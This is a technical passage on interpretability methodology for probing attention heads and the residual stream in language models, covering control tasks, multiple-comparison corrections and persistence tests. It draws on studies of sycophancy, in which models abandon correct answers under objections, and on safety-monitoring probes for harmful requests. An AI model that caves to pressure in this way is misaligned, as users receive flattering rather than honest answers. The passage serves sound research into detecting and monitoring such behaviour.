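A researcher who studies sycophancy can't assign the labels, because the model's own response determines them. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) dealt with this by comparing activations only within the same question, so that the question's topic and difficulty cancel out. They asked eight models trivia questions from a pool of 568 and objected to the answers in four ways: plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, an expression of distress and an appeal to other people's opinions. They kept the questions on which a model abandoned its correct answer after one objection but not after another. For Qwen2.5 7B, 75 questions met this criterion.

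Two dialogues about the same question still differ in the wording of the objection, and Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that probes may detect this difference. The prompts have to differ somehow, because identical prompts produce identical activations, which no probe could separate. But the researcher can balance the dialogues so that each wording occurs equally often when the model yields to the objection and when it doesn't.

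All dialogues about one question, including paraphrases of it, should also stay on the same side of the train-test split. Li and colleagues reported 83.3% accuracy for their best truthfulness head, but they split TruthfulQA by question-answer pair. There were about seven pairs per question, so nearly every question in their validation set also appeared in training with other answers. Some questions have many more false answers than true ones, so a probe could gain accuracy just by recognising the question. Aamir and Bin Adil fit a direction on all questions but one, score the dialogues about the remaining question, and repeat this for every question.

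Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations at the last token of the prompt so that the model's second answer couldn't give the label away. That isn't possible when the label concerns something that develops as the model writes, but a second model that sees only the text can serve as a baseline. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 while it was still reasoning to predict which of four options it would choose. They also gave the unfinished reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked which option the text pointed to. On easy questions, the probes predicted the choice well before Gemini could. The gap may be somewhat too large, because they instructed Gemini not to solve the question itself and to abstain when in doubt.

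Leaked answers can hide an artifact as well as create one. The model that rewrote Devbunova's chats sometimes filled in an answer. With those answers included, the format-based probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 94–95% as tests.

### Control tasks, shuffled labels and positive controls

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, using activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always get tag 17, for example. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can solve it only by memorising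 each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

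All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

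Low selectivity may be a sign that a probe is exploiting spurious features, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but it can also arise because the activations clearly identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, even though other evidence suggested the method was poor at learning tasks by itself. The paper attributes this score to word identity, which the activations contain and which is all the control task requires. A high control score can therefore reflect the content of the activations as well as the power of the probe.

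In a head study the labels usually belong to whole dialogues, so the control has to assign random labels to something that recurs across dialogues. A researcher could give each question one random label, use it for all dialogues about that question, and test the probe on new dialogues about the same questions. A high score would mean that the head's output identifies the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for position. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will recover the answer, which happens more often for activations from early in the chain. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can predict them only from position. The real probes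 beat this shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The simplest control gives each example its own random label, so the labels follow no pattern that carries over to new examples. Boppana and colleagues used it for their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and then classifies the weighted average. On unseen questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice with 87.98% accuracy. After training on random labels, it scored 28.24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing (both figures are for the best layer). The comparison makes a lucky result or a leak between training and test data unlikely. Boppana and colleagues also take it to show that the probe reads out information rather than doing extra computation of its own. It can't show that, because even a very powerful probe would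 score at chance on new questions with random labels. A linear probe on single tokens reached only 31.85%. The attention probe may do better because the model holds its choice at only a few tokens, as Boppana and colleagues suggest, or because the probe combines clues that the model never combines.

Shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the words in the prompt, so a probe that only detects those words can still far outperform a shuffled-label control. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tested probes on recognising ten emotions. Shuffled labels gave 10.6% accuracy, and the best probe, on layer 11, reached 63.6%. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 54.6%, so using activations instead added nine points.

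Shuffling labels within groups is a stricter control than shuffling them across the whole dataset. If a model gives in on 90% of dialogues about one question and 10% about another, shuffling across all dialogues destroys that pattern, so a probe that only recognises the question will score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling only among dialogues about the same question preserves the pattern. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens, exchanging labels only between tokens of similar frequency, length and type. Testing the probe on a network with random weights keeps the real labels but removes what the model learned in training, so neither control can replace the other.

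A positive control guards against the opposite error, in which a fault in the analysis hides a real signal. Aamir and Bin Adil used their full procedure to separate dialogues with an objection from dialogues without one, and got an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. A low score would have pointed to a fault such as reading the wrong token or misaligning the labels. They conclude that their failure to find a sycophancy signal in the same models is evidence that no usable one exists. However, an objection is easy to detect, so passing this control doesn't show that the procedure would detect a faint signal. In their smallest model, only 17 questions produced both outcomes, and they call that test underpowered. A more demanding control is to add small vectors of varying length to the activations of the positive examples and find the shortest one that the analysis still detects.

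### The best of 784 heads

Qwen2.5 7B has 784 attention heads. Suppose none of them carries any information about the label, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level. On average, about 39 heads (784 × 0.05) will still appear significant.

The best of them will look impressive. For a probe with no information, the AUROC on n₁ positive and n₀ negative test examples varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

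√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

With 60 examples of each kind, the standard deviation is √(121 / 43,200), or about 0.053. The largest of 784 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.17 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected highest AUROC is 0.5 + 3.17 × 0.053, or about 0.67. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Expected to pass at 5% | Expected best AUROC | Best AUROC exceeded one time in 20 |
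|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 30 layers | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 784 heads | 39 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1,920 heads | 96 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The problem shrinks quickly with more data. With 600 examples of each kind, the best of 784 uninformative heads should score only about 0.55. Li and colleagues had more than a thousand validation pairs, so picking the best of 1,024 heads could have raised their top accuracy by roughly five points, far too little to explain 83.3%.

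One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) used it to search GPT-2 small's 144 heads for ones that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text, and found four. The paper then drew 10,000 random groups of four heads and found none as extreme, but this adds nothing, because the four had been chosen for being extreme. Further controls showed that one of the four attends to all earlier text, repeated or not. The correction can't rule out such a confound, because it only guards against chance results.

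With shuffled labels, Bonferroni is also expensive. For 784 heads the threshold is 0.05 / 784, or about 0.00006, and a p-value that small requires at least 15,679 shuffles for every head. Recording the maximum over all heads needs far fewer:

1. Run the complete search on the real labels and record the best head's score.
2. Shuffle the labels within questions, using the same shuffle for every head.
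3. Retrain the probes on all heads and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times.
5. Compare the real best score with the 200 recorded maxima.

If the real score exceeds 95% of the maxima, a head this good would be unlikely to appear anywhere in the model by chance. Any other head above the same threshold also passes. The activations don't change between shuffles, so the method accounts for the overlapping information that many heads carry. It also doesn't assume a normal distribution, which matters because the null distributions of real heads can have heavy tails.

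Aamir and Bin Adil used 200 shuffles. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of 336 heads had an AUROC of 0.677, just below the threshold of 0.678 from the maxima. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best head scored 0.840, above the threshold of 0.821. The formula's threshold for that model, shown in the table, is only 0.70, so a researcher who relied on it would have accepted many heads that score below the threshold from the shuffles.

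Every choice that depends on the labels, including the choice of token, layer, regularisation strength and number of heads, has to be repeated in each shuffled trial. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) narrows its search to 192 heads, then to 48, ranks these and decides how many to keep, and it repeats this whole sequence in every shuffled trial. Shuffling the labels only after selecting the heads would leave out most of the opportunities for a lucky result.

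An AUROC of 0.840 that passes the test is still probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 784 scores. To estimate how well the head predicts the label, the researcher can choose it on one set of questions and score it once on another. This tests only one head, so with 60 examples of each kind an AUROC of 0.59 would be significant. However, splitting the questions leaves fewer for choosing the head.

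The same arithmetic affects comparisons between heads and the residual stream. A typical study reports the best of several hundred heads next to the best of about thirty layers. If neither carries any signal, the table gives 0.67 for the best head and 0.61 for the best layer, so heads appear to be ahead by 0.06 through selection alone. The best head beat the best layer in seven of Aamir and Bin Adil's eight models, and they attribute the advantage to selection. A fair comparison picks the best head and the best layer on the same training questions, then scores both on the same new questions.

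### Other training runs

These controls apply to one trained model. The same architecture trained from different random starting weights predicts text about equally well, but may split the computation differently among its heads. Heads can't be matched across runs by their numbers, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's behaviour.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how often a head has a counterpart in other training runs. They trained 26 small architectures with up to 124 million parameters, most of them 50 times and the largest 5 times. They used cosine similarity to compare each head's attention weights on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the highest score. A head's stability is the average of these highest scores over all the other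 runs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip was larger in deeper models and grew as prompts lengthened from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, they found that unstable heads in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions than stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

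Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream after attention was more similar across runs than the heads were. The size of the difference is hard to judge because they compared heads by their attention weights and the stream by centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of prompts as similar. The stream also contains the token embeddings, which identify the same words in every run. Two heads with matching attention weights may still carry different information.

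Researchers tend to report sycophancy and truthfulness signals in the middle layers. A finding that head 18 in layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B predicts whether the model will give way can be true, and useful for monitoring that model, without implying that another training run would produce such a head. Testing a claim about the architecture requires several training runs, with a new search over heads in each. The claim would then be that some head at about the same depth, or the residual stream there, carries the signal.

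Few developers release more than one training run of a large model, although Bali and colleagues mention a set of Pythia models with nine runs. Testing related models is a weaker substitute. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that the five Qwen2.5 models they tested were pretrained separately, whereas the two smaller Llama models derive from the 8-billion-parameter one, so agreement among the Llamas is weaker evidence. A fine-tuned copy is an even weaker replication because it inherits its heads from the original.

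## Probing the residual stream after the head has written to it

After a head passes the controls, the next step is to check whether its signal persists in the residual stream, which is all that later layers read. The signal persists if a probe can still decode the label there.

### The procedure

Only the point in the model where the probe reads should change between measurements. If the examples or the token also changed, they could account for a difference in scores.

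1. Choose the head on one set of questions and keep other questions for testing.
2. Run the model once on each dialogue and record, at one token, the head output, the head contribution (with the extra normalisation in Gemma models), the attention-block output, the stream after attention, the stream after the MLP and the stream after each later layer.
3. Train a probe at each point on the same labels and training questions. Tune the regularisation separately for each probe, by cross-validation within those questions.
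4. Score every probe by AUROC on the same test questions.
5. Draw the test questions again at random with replacement, recompute the difference between neighbouring points, and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

Step 5 uses differences between scores because an odd dialogue tends to lower the score at every point, and subtracting partly cancels this shared error. The difference can be clear even when the intervals for the separate scores overlap.

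| Score falls between | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Head output and head contribution | The fit: the projection normally loses nothing, but the probe now has 4,096 weights to learn instead of 128 |
| Head contribution and attention-block output | Other heads in the layer vary along the same directions or write the opposite signal |
| Attention-block output and stream after attention | Earlier layers wrote larger or opposing variation along those directions |
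| Stream after attention and stream after the MLP | The MLP adds unrelated variation or cancels the signal |
| Stream after the MLP and later layers | Later layers add more variation or cancel the signal, perhaps after copying it to another token |

The step in the first row helps calibrate the others. Suppose the AUROC is 0.85 on z_h and 0.79 on W_O^h z_h. The model loses no information between the two, so the 0.06 drop comes from fitting more weights with the same data. A score of 0.79 in the stream would therefore not be evidence that the signal had weakened between the head and the stream.

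Scores can also rise between the attention-block output and the stream after attention, which often means that the stream carried the label before the head wrote anything.

Some models, such as GPT-J and the Pythia models, lack one of these points because they run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads x rather than x'. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained probes for grammatical structure after every change to the stream. A model with L layers has 2L such points if attention and the MLP run one after the other, but only L if they run in parallel. In a parallel layer, a researcher can still add the head contributions to x by hand, but no part of the model reads the result. The next layer is the first to read what the head wrote, so the point to probe is the stream after the whole layer.

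### Refitted probes

A probe retrained from scratch at each point in the residual stream tests whether the label is linearly decodable there. It can use directions that the head never writes to, so a high score does not show that the head's signal reached that point.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a signal that clearly passes the persistence test. A model that processes nested brackets has to keep track of the last bracket still open, and the attention pattern shows which bracket that is without any trained probe. A probe on the residual stream also identified it with an accuracy of 1.000, on ordinary test sequences as well as on longer and more deeply nested ones. On the longer and the more deeply nested sequences, however, no version of a probe for nesting depth had a positive R², so none did better than always guessing the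 average. A persistence test should include some data unlike the training data, because a refitted probe may have learned something that accompanies the label only in the training data.

Refitted probes are hard to compare with head probes because the stream is much larger than a head's output. With 400 training dialogues, a probe on the stream's 4,096 numbers can usually separate the two groups perfectly whatever their labels, while a probe on a head's 128 numbers usually can't. The stream's coordinates can also differ greatly in scale. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. An L2 penalty favours large coordinates even if they have little to do with the label. Standardising each coordinate on the training data prevents this.

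Keeping only the strongest principal components of the stream would equalize the number of weights, but these components may not contain the label. In the bracket models, the top ten components predicted nesting depth worse than the full stream did, with an R² of 0.08 even on ordinary test sequences.

Another option is to view the stream through the head's own 128 directions. Write W for W_O^h, and let P = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, which undoes the output projection as long as the projection loses no dimensions. Applied to the stream after attention, it gives

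P x' = z_h + P (x + contributions of the other heads)

P x' is the head output plus everything else the stream contains along the same directions. A probe on P x' has 128 weights, the same number as the probe on z_h, so a drop between the two reflects the added material, not a difference in the number of weights.

### Fixed directions

A fixed-direction test takes a read-out from the head and applies it to the residual stream without retraining, to check whether that particular signal arrived. Two directions are natural candidates, and they need different treatment.

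One is the mean difference in head output between the two groups, μ (written δ earlier), which the head writes to the stream as

v = W_O^h μ

The researcher estimates μ on the training questions, computes v · x' for each test dialogue and calculates the AUROC of these scores. Layers only add to the stream, so the signal along v remains after the MLP and in later layers unless another component writes in the opposite direction. The researcher can therefore use v to probe the stream at every later point.

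The other candidate is the probe's weight vector, w, which doesn't map to the stream in the same way. Suppose the read-out in the stream has weights u. Its score on this head's contribution is

u · (W_O^h z_h) = ((W_O^h)ᵀ u) · z_h

For this to equal the original score, w · z_h, whatever z_h is, u has to satisfy

(W_O^h)ᵀ u = w

Multiplying w by W_O^h instead gives the wrong read-out in general. Suppose a head has two outputs, the stream has three coordinates, and the projection maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 0.1 z₂, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1) has the score z₁ + z₂. Multiplying those weights by the projection gives (1, 0.1, 0), and the score in the stream becomes z₁ + 0.01 z₂, which gives almost no weight to the second output. The correct read-out is (1, 10, c), which restores z₁ + z₂ for any value of c.

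The choice of c matters whenever the stream contains anything besides this head's contribution. In Llama 3 8B, u has 4,096 entries and has to satisfy only 128 equations, so there are infinitely many solutions. They all give the same value for this head's contribution but different values for the rest of the stream. The shortest solution is u = Pᵀw, which is equivalent to applying the original head probe to P x'. Another sensible choice is the solution along which the rest of the stream varies least. Finding it takes no labels, so it can't overfit to them.

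The vectors w and μ point in different directions because a probe also learns to cancel noise. Suppose a head's outputs are (s + n, n), where s depends on the label and n is noise unrelated to it. The mean difference lies entirely along the first output, but the best probe has weights (1, −1) because subtracting the second output removes the noise. Someone who took w to show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second output contains some of it.

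Neuroscientists meet this problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes decoders that put weight on sources with no relevant signal simply to cancel correlated noise. The usual remedy is a formula by Haufe and colleagues, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to find the brain areas that contributed to a decoder's decisions. For a single probe on a head output it is

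a = Σ_z w / Var(w · z_h)

where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the head outputs. In the example, let s have variance 1 and n variance 4. Then Σ_z has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), the product Σ_z w is (1, 0), and the noise output drops out. The result, a, describes what varies together with the probe's score, so it maps to the stream as μ does, to W_O^h a. For a standard linear discriminant, a and μ are parallel.

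If the fixed direction fails but a refitted probe succeeds, the stream contains the label in some other form, which may have nothing to do with the head. If the fixed direction succeeds, the stream contains the signal along the direction the head would write to, though another component may have written it there.

### Information and readability

The model computes the stream after attention entirely from x and the layer's head outputs. The sum therefore can't contain more information about the label than these contain together. In the notation of information theory, where I(Y; X) is the amount of information that X carries about Y,

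I(label; x') ≤ I(label; x, z_1, …, z_32)

The MLP at a token takes only x' as input, so I(label; x'') ≤ I(label; x') as well. Both are cases of the data processing inequality, the result that processing data can't add information. Later layers can still add information at this token, because their heads read from other tokens.

The limit applies to all the inputs together, so the stream can contain more or less information about the label than any one head's output. Suppose one head writes s + n, a noisy version of the label signal s, and another writes −n along the same direction. The second output is useless alone, but the two sum to exactly s. If one head instead writes s and another writes −s, the sum is zero, even though a probe on either head's output would predict the label well.

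Nor does the inequality limit the score of a linear probe. Say the stream has two features, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and the label is positive when they match. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe on a and b can do better than an AUROC of 0.5. Two neurons in the MLP can compute

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 2 when the features match and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe after the MLP reaches an AUROC of 1. The information was there all along, in a form that the probe couldn't use.

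*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as how much a restricted class of predictors can learn from the data. Under this definition, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting an intercepted message makes it readable without adding anything to it. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives an example closer to language models, noting that learning from embeddings is easier than learning from n-grams, the short word sequences used in older methods.

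A linear probe's score can therefore rise after the MLP even if the MLP added no information, and fall even if no information was lost. A low score at one token is even weaker evidence that the information is absent. When Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, the linear probe did only slightly better than chance even near the end of the reasoning, although the attention probe could usually extract the model's choice from the whole sequence.

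It also helps to keep probing well past the head's own layer, because a probe that stops in the middle layers could miss a label that later computation makes easy to read. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied multiple-choice and similar prompts in 14 models. In the middle layers, the vectors at different tokens varied along only a few shared directions, and they spread out again later. The models' preference for one answer over another became readable well after this compressed stage.

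### How far noise alone lowers the score

Suppose a fixed direction gives each dialogue a score, normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. Let d' be the gap between the two group averages divided by this standard deviation. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also normal, with the gap as its mean and √2 times the original standard deviation. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

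AUROC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. In the head output, let the gap be 2 and the standard deviation 1. Then d' is 2 and the AUROC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

Let the output projection multiply the head's score by a gain k, and let the rest of the stream add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gap becomes 2k and the standard deviation √(k² + 1), so

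d' = 2k / √(k² + 1)

The table gives the result for several cases.

| Reading | Gap | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head output | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Stream, gain 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Stream, gain 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Stream, ten such heads with gain 0.1 each | 2 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Stream, gain 1, other components add a gap of 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Stream, gain 1, other components add a gap of −2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

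Independent noise always lowers the score along a fixed direction. With a gain of 0.1, the score falls almost to chance, even though the head's output is unchanged and its signal is genuine. Ten such heads, each with its own independent noise, would together bring the AUROC back to 0.91. A model that spreads a computation over many heads can therefore have a strong signal in the stream but only a faint one from any single head.

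A refitted probe may recover much of the lost AUROC. Suppose the noise that the rest of the stream adds along the head's direction also appears by itself along another direction. The probe can then subtract that noise, which leaves the head's signal at its original AUROC of 0.92 for any gain above zero. Later layers also multiply the stream by learned matrices, so they can do the same subtraction. Amplifying the head's direction without subtracting the noise would not help them, because the signal and the noise would grow together.

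A faint signal also takes more data to detect. With 60 test dialogues of each kind, an AUROC of 0.56 is only about one standard deviation above chance. Detecting it four times out of five, at the 5% level, would take about 330 of each kind. With only 60, a report that the signal "does not persist" would often be wrong.

### Attention outputs and the stream in published studies

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, compared the two places in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams or weapons, with ten harmful prompts per kind and ten harmless ones. They read the output of the whole attention block, not single heads. They then tested the probes on unfamiliar data, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems, and took the highest of the 55 scores for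 each.

| Average over probes or layers | Attention-block output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar data | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that probes on the attention output do better than probes on the residual stream on almost every measure, but the advantage is hard to interpret. The difference in test accuracy is negligible. The difference in AUROC is larger, but a few stream probes with very low values, down to 0.37, pull the stream average down, and such failures can easily occur with only 20 prompts. A test set of a tenth of the data would contain only two prompts, so the test sets probably consist of individual tokens. If tokens from the same prompt also appeared in training, all these scores are too high.

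On the unfamiliar data, the stream probes usually classified the mathematics problems as harmless but missed most of the harmful requests. This can happen when a probe ranks the prompts well but its cut-off is in the wrong place. An AUROC on the same 200 prompts would show whether the attention output ranks them better. A gap of 0.05 is also small for 200 prompts, since the standard error of a single accuracy near 0.6 is about 0.035.

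He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found a larger gap using much more data. Their probes monitor conversations for attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. On the chemical test sets, probes on attention and MLP activations outperformed probes on the residual stream by 7–12% in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

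These percentages refer to log-space AUROC, which counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives the lowest rates extra weight. This metric suits a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms, but it magnifies small differences between good probes. In the normal model above, reducing d' from 3.0 to 2.7 lowers ordinary AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.97, but the share of harmful conversations that the probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 65%.

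Much of the chemical result also comes from the MLP. With the probe that He and colleagues propose, MLP activations beat the residual stream by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 points in the three models, and beat attention activations by up to 9.8 points. On the biological test sets, the best alternative to the stream was only 1.5 to 3.6 points ahead. In Llama 3.1, attention beat the stream by 1.5 points on the biological sets and beat the MLP by up to 3.5, which would put the MLP about two points behind the stream. Their summary that attention and MLP activations consistently do better than the stream is therefore too strong.

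He and colleagues gave each probe the activations of all layers at once. The attention and MLP outputs in a layer add up to the difference between the stream at the end of that layer and at the end of the previous one. A linear probe on the stream could therefore reconstruct this sum by giving neighbouring layers opposite weights, although it could not separate attention from the MLP. Such weights may be hard to find in the 10 or 20 passes through the data that He and colleagues allowed, so some of the gap may exist because the stream probe was hard to train rather than because the stream lacks the information.

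For monitoring, a probe's score on new data matters more than the reason for that score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) read the residual stream at one middle layer and found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. Such a mismatch between training and use could easily outweigh a difference of a few points in score between read-out locations.

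Probes for other labels are more accurate on the stream than on attention outputs. Li and Subramani compared the two in BERT and newer models. For predicting a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*), accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.2–0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6–0.9 on the stream. For grammatical features such as tense, accuracy was 0.7–1.0 on both, and slightly higher on the stream. The stream starts with the current word's embedding, whereas attention outputs mix in information from other words.

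Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama 3 8B passages that either supported or contradicted the answer it had memorised. Probes at the last token distinguished the two cases increasingly well up to layer 14, where accuracy on the residual stream was about 90%. After that, accuracy on the stream declined slightly, while accuracy on attention and MLP outputs fell well below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later blocks add no information about the conflict. The stream still carries what earlier layers wrote, but a late attention block's output contains only what that block adds.

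Whether the attention output or the residual stream scores higher therefore depends partly on where the label enters the model. At a layer where attention has just fetched the relevant information, the attention output may be clean and the stream noisy. Ten layers later, the information may remain only in the stream. Shah and colleagues averaged over all layers, which mixes these situations.

Comparisons between single heads and the stream also have to account for selection, since a model has many more heads than layers to choose from. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted mean-difference directions separately for every head and for the stream before each layer, using the same token, questions and splits. The table shows their best results in the three models where the stream direction met their standard of 0.70.

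| Model | Best head | AUROC | Best point in the stream | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Layer 18 | 0.840 | Before layer 19 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Layer 36 | 0.800 | Before layer 31 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 16 | 0.716 | Before layer 24 | 0.710 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the stream scores best at the first point recorded after the best head's layer. We would expect this if the head's signal reached the stream, but Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a new direction there, so the scores don't show that it did. In Qwen2.5 14B, the stream scores best five layers before the best head writes to it, so that head cannot have produced the signal at that point.

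An artifact does not necessarily produce a lower score in the stream either. Li and Subramani's results for dictionary forms show that the current word's identity can be much easier to decode from the stream than from attention outputs. A head probe that relied only on that word would probably pass the persistence test easily.

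## What a head adds to the residual stream and how long it lasts

A head can pass the persistence test without adding anything useful. Layers only add to the residual stream, so if a probe can decode a label just before a head writes, it can usually decode it just afterwards. A head that the model relies on can also fail the test, because later layers may use its signal and then remove it, obscure it or store it in another form. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the head added and, separately, what happened to that signal afterwards.

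### Labels that were already in the stream

Suppose that just before a head writes to the residual stream, dialogues in which the model will give way score 2 higher on average than the others along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.92. The head then adds 0.2 to the gap, along with independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap is now 2.2 and the standard deviation is √(1² + 0.1²), or 1.005, so the AUROC rises to 0.94.

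A probe on the head's output scores 0.92, because the output's gap is also twice its noise. A researcher who probes only the head and the stream after attention will find 0.92 and 0.94 and conclude that the head's signal persists, even though the stream would have scored 0.92 without the head.

The head may not even contribute the extra 0.02. If it attends only to the current token, it may write a copy of the stream's score at a tenth of the size. The copy's gap and noise are again 0.2 and 0.1, but its noise is just the stream's noise scaled down. Adding the copy multiplies every score by 1.1, so the ranking of the dialogues doesn't change. The last column of the table shows a probe that receives the stream's and head's scores as separate inputs.

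| What the head writes | Head alone | Stream before | Stream after | Stream before and head, as two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the stream's score, gap 0.2, noise 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Independent evidence, gap 0.2, noise 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Independent evidence, gap 2, noise 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The head probe's score is the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to distinguish a copy from new evidence, or a weak contribution from a strong one.

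The persistence test can hardly fail if the probe is flexible enough. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last token. The proof covers models that start from random weights, train by gradient descent and use smooth activation functions. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no matches. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines whether the model will give way, so a probe could in principle recover that label at the last token throughout the model. In practice, the differences between vectors may be far too small or tangled for a probe to use.

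### Measuring what the head added

Four measurements compare the residual stream with and without the head's contribution, W_O^h z_h. All four use the same training and test questions.

1. **Gain.** Train one probe on x, the stream before attention, and another on x + W_O^h z_h. Report the difference in AUROC with a paired confidence interval. Comparing x with the stream after attention, x', gives the gain from the whole layer.
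2. **Subtraction.** Train a probe on x' − W_O^h z_h and see how far its score falls below that of a probe on x'.
3. **Comparison heads.** Repeat the first measurement with the contributions of randomly chosen heads, rescaled to the same average length as the contribution under study.
4. **Erasure.** Remove the label linearly from x, recompute the head's output, and see how much of the label its contribution restores.

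With 60 test dialogues of each kind, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.026. That is larger than the 0.02 gain in the example, so an unpaired comparison could easily miss the gain. AUROC also compresses gains near the top of its range, so d' is worth reporting too.

Subtracting a baseline's probe score from a head's probe score can also hide what the head adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, consider a vector that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this vector would do worse than one on plain word embeddings, and the difference would be negative even though the vector adds information. They instead probe the baseline alone, then the baseline and the new vector together, and report the difference, much like the earlier check with the bag-of-words score.

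In RoBERTa, an early language model, plain differences suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The conditional scores showed that only the information already available in the word embeddings fades, while information that the model takes from context lasts into much deeper layers. In ELMo, the plain difference for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional difference fell only from 0.22 to 0.20.

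For a head, the baseline is x and the new vector is z_h. If the head attends only to the current token, z_h is W_V x_i, and with unlimited data a linear probe would gain almost nothing from it. With a few hundred dialogues, the probe may still gain from it, because z_h has far fewer dimensions than x. One control is to replace z_h with W_V x_i. If the probe does better with z_h, the head has brought in information from other tokens.

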